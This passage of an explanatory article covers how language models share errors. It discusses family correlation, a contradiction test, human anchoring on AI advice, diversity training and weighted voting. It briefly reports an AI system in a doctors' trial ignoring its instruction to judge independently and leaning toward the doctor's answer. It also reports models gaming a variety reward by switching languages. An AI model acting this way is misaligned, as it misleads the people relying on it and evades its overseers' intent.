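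Two models from different families had less correlated errors than two from the same family, but both accepted a false claim about as often. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for cross-family pairs, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise came from two models that were less accurate than average and, as the only models from their families, could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the share was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

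Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. The specific pair of models a person consults therefore matters much more than whether they belong to the same family.

### Why accuracy matters as much as variety

Gorbett and colleagues explain this result with the formula used earlier for the cat owner's two chatbots. The probability that both models are wrong is the product of their error rates plus an amount that depends on how correlated their errors are. Switching to a model from a different family reduces only the second part. The table applies the formula to models that accept about a fifth of false claims.

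| Pair of models | Share of false claims each accepts | Error correlation | Share both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families, equally accurate | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, one less accurate | 20% and 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |
| Same family, both more accurate | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Choosing a second model from another family loses the whole benefit of lower correlation if that model accepts 26% of false claims. Improving both models until each accepts 15% of false claims helps nearly twice as much as changing families, because it reduces both parts of the formula.

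Liu found that panels tended to improve more on their best member when their members' errors were less correlated. But a model's family is a weak guide to which errors it shares with other models. In Liu's tests, the average error correlation was 0.52 within a family and 0.47 across families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended mostly on which models they combined. The safest way to choose a second model is therefore to test it on questions similar to one's own that have known answers.

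### A test that needs no known answers

People often lack such questions, so Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that works without them. It gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of errors the models share.

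Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the test detects the shared error. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Those answers are wrong but consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from the answers of two models that correctly accepted the true claim and rejected the false one. The test can therefore show only that the rate of shared error is at least 6%, when the true rate is 10%.

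The cat owner could try this by asking each chatbot, in separate conversations, whether the plant is harmless to cats and whether it is poisonous to them. If both chatbots say yes to both questions, the owner knows they share an error. If both consistently call the plant harmless, they may be right, or they may have learned from the same mistaken gardening page.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers were false, and the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. These figures are medians across pairs of models, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' answers alone cannot establish a higher minimum without further assumptions.

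The test also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. A developer could train a model never to contradict itself without correcting any of its false beliefs, and the test would find almost none of them. The test requires statements that are exact opposites. "The café is open on Mondays" and "the café is closed on Mondays" could both be true if the café opens only in the morning.

Low confidence can also help identify false claims that both models accept. Among the claims both accepted, Gorbett and colleagues picked out the 10% on which at least one probe was least certain. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of claims picked at random. But the more accurate probe's confidence was a better guide alone than when combined with the other probe's, which is another reason to prioritize accuracy over difference when choosing a model.

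### Different evidence and different methods

A check is most useful when it can't have the same source of error as the chatbot. For the cat owner, a vet's case records provide different evidence, and a laboratory test of the leaves provides both different evidence and a different method. A plant database might provide neither if its editors copied the gardening page.

Gradient Institute recommends combining human review, fixed rules and AI judges with different training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers must come from better models or from grounding in sources, not from consensus. When a chatbot quotes the relevant article of a law, the reader can check the answer against the law itself instead of relying on a second chatbot's opinion.

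*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do research. Formal proof comes first, followed by running code and physical measurement. Human judgment and the opinions of other models are near the bottom. But even physical measurements have to be interpreted. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

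Outsiders also need enough information to repeat a check. Code was published for 83% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were published for only 38%.

Some questions allow no external check. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a war had been avoided, or recover what a poet meant by a line if no notes survive. No measurement can show how much the suffering of fish matters. Other checks come too late, as when engineers must judge now whether a dam will last a century. People can still check parts of such answers, for example by testing whether fish respond to painkillers or comparing a forecaster's earlier predictions with what happened. For the rest, they have to judge the arguments, and people who reason from different starting points are more likely to notice a bad premise.

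### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A human check is independent only if the AI's answer has not already shaped it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A hospital that treated these radiologists as an independent check on the AI would often have been counting the AI's opinion twice.

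An obvious remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI recommendation matched an expert panel's choice in six scenarios and was plausible but misleading in the other six. Half of the 160 trainees who saw recommendations made their own choice first.

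When the advice was misleading, judging first multiplied the trainees' odds of a correct final answer by 1.9. When the advice was good, judging first multiplied those odds by 0.82, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.13, so the loss may have been large or there may have been none.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is good. Based on Yan's estimates, judging first would change these figures to 56% and 77%. It would improve accuracy overall only if more than about one recommendation in six were misleading. Half the recommendations in the experiment were misleading, which is probably a far higher share than people get from a good chatbot on familiar subjects.

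A trial with 70 American doctors fits this explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors scored 85% on difficult cases when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so they had relatively little bad advice to guard against.

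In the trial, doctors who judged a case first then pasted their answers into the AI system. It had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, and that its opinion leaned toward the doctor's. Someone who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should therefore ask for it before revealing their own.

### Training and prompting for variety

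Developers can also try to make models' answers more varied. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a request, and training favors those with the highest quality scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that multiplies each reply's score by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning.

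Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug" and have a quality score of 0.9 each. The other two differ from every other joke and score 0.7 each. Each pun differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its score is multiplied by 2/3 and falls to 0.6. The two distinct jokes keep their 0.7 and so receive more reinforcement.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on two Llama models. The table shows how many different replies a model gave, on average, when it answered the same request repeatedly, and how often GPT-4o preferred its replies to a reference model's.

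| | Different replies, 8B model | Preferred, 8B model | Different replies, 70B model | Preferred, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Ordinary training made the replies better but less varied, while DARLING improved both quality and variety. On competition mathematics, where a wrong answer scores zero however original it is, DARLING raised single-try accuracy over ordinary training by 3.5 points for a small Qwen model and 1.9 points for a larger one. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The only sign of a loss was on one set of difficult requests, where the 8B model's win rate was 31.1% instead of 33.9%, a gap that could be chance.

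The effect of rewarding variety depends on how variety is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, models often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

These gains appeared within a single model, and the experiments did not test whether two models trained this way make different mistakes. For example, two chatbots could each learn to tell the same five jokes. The method suits brainstorming better than factual questions, because a question such as when a bridge opened has only one correct answer.

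Users can get some variety without retraining. One technique, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, then pick among them according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this is meant to counter the preference for familiar-sounding replies that models pick up from human raters. But asking for many answers without probabilities may work just as well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A single answer covered 6.1%, and ten covered 48.2%.

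*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested whether models that reason before answering give more varied answers if they skip the reasoning. Variety did not recover on any task, and quality fell. Restoring part of the original model seems more promising. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) returned some of a post-trained model's layers to their pretrained state, which made its answers more varied while keeping most of them correct.

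Retrieval can add variety too, as Wright and colleagues found when they gave models web passages. But if every chatbot searches the same index and reads the same top results, retrieval also gives them a new common source.

### Can better weighting rescue a panel?

A panel of models might do better if the more reliable members counted for more. For independent voters on a yes/no question, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is:

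log [p / (1 − p)]

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better model should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones.

Finding the weights normally requires questions with known answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated them from how the models' answers related to one another. With four strong models, weighted voting beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the weighted panel scored 90.4%, the majority vote 89.3% and the best single model 91.0%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%.

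If most of the panel has learned the same myth, this approach will make the models that repeat it look reliable because they agree, and the model that answers correctly look unreliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that weighted voting, the best possible method for independent judges, can be suboptimal when judges share hidden causes of error.

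Using questions with known answers may help only a little if the method considers only the models' votes. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and independent voters, even with the correct answers available. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) did better by also using the content of the replies. Kallem trained a program on about 3,200 questions to choose which of three small models to trust, based on how similar their replies were, the quality of their reasoning and each model's past accuracy. The program was right on 60.3% of new questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for the majority vote.

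That gain required running three models on every question, which roughly tripled the cost, and someone would have to retrain the program whenever a model changed. The gain may also disappear on unfamiliar subjects, where the patterns the program learned may not hold.

### What institutions could do

Proposals to protect diversity often combine two kinds of independence. Organizational independence means that systems have different owners, budgets and incentives. Statistical independence, the kind that makes agreement good evidence, concerns only their answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 made nearly identical mistakes even though they came from rival companies. One company could also train two models on very different data.

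Organizational independence limits the harm when a company changes its chatbot's instructions, as happened with Grok, or when a government pressures a developer. It does little to guard against a myth that appears in every company's training text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that systems are independent, partly because vendors evaluate their products with the same tests.

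**Disclosure.** Gradient Institute argues that organizations should consider where their models come from when they assess risk. This would be easier if developers disclosed their training data and which models they had distilled. A hospital could then avoid checking one model with another that had learned from it. But developers have reasons to object, since disclosure could reveal trade secrets, invite copyright claims and show propagandists which websites to target. The hospital also still wouldn't know how many errors the models share, because a list of sources doesn't show what a model learned from each. Publishing every model's answers to a common set of questions would reveal less about training and let anyone calculate how strongly the models' errors correlate, though only for those kinds of question.

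**Public and national models.** ITU's *The Monoculture Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program for a session at the United Nations telecommunications agency, calls diversity a condition for AI safety and a matter of "epistemic sovereignty" for countries that have little part in building AI. A national model trained on local archives, court records and languages could provide information that other models lack. It would also keep working if a foreign company withdrew its service.

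Such a model is expensive, however, and may be less statistically independent than its owners expect. A country with little digital text might train it on the same English web pages that everyone uses, or on another model's output. If the new model is less accurate than existing ones, it could share as many errors with them as a better model from a familiar family would. A government could also use its model to promote its own version of events.

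Changing whose preferences shape existing models would probably cost less. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. It also found that the usual ways of collecting preferences miss this range because people choose between replies that are too alike. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports a proposal that reviewers from different countries judge replies by several standards instead of one Western standard. Such changes could widen the range of values and styles in models' replies, but they would do little to correct factual errors such as a false date.

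**Outside evaluators.** An evaluator with no stake in a product has less reason to overlook its faults. But if the evaluator uses AI judges that share the product's blind spots, it will miss the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that AI judges, however many there are, still test software against a specification they did not write and cannot question. If the specification is wrong, every judge may approve a faulty program. Evaluators therefore need experts who can challenge the test, as well as questions the developer has not seen.

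Besides accuracy, evaluators could score models on the range of valid answers and explanations each one offers, as *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* proposes. This would expose an AI tutor that can give only one proof of a theorem. But developers might respond by padding replies with weak alternatives, so evaluators would have to check that each alternative is sound.

Gradient Institute also suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a question is ambiguous or new. That limit matters because capable models should agree on school arithmetic, and having a person review every unanimous answer would waste most of that person's time. Gradient Institute accepts that more diverse systems may be less consistent and less efficient. An organization might reasonably accept these drawbacks for medical diagnoses but not for low-stakes tasks such as writing party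 invitations.
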